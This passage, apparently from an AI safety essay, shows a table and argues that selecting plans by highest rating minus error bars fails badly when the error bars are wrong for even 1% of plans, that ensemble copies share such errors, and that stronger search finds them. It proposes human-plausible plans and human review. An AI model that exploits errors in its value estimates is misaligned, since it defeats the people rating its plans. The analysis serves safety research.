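| Highest rating minus two error bars, all correct | 8% |
| Highest rating minus two error bars, with 0.1 instead of 3 for the ten plans | 98% |

Correct error bars nearly solve the problem, but if they are wrong for just 1% of the plans, the problem is worse than with no error bars. These errors would barely change the result of a coverage test on randomly chosen plans, because the error bars are right for the other 99%.

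Copies retrained on sampled labels could easily have this weakness, because they can all share an error of the network they started from. A system that searches harder is also more likely to find a situation where they share one. It would be safer to choose among plans that people might plausibly propose, and to ask people to rate the leading candidates before acting on them. But people's ratings can differ from a situation's true value, so even perfect agreement between the error bars and those ratings would not show that the people were right.
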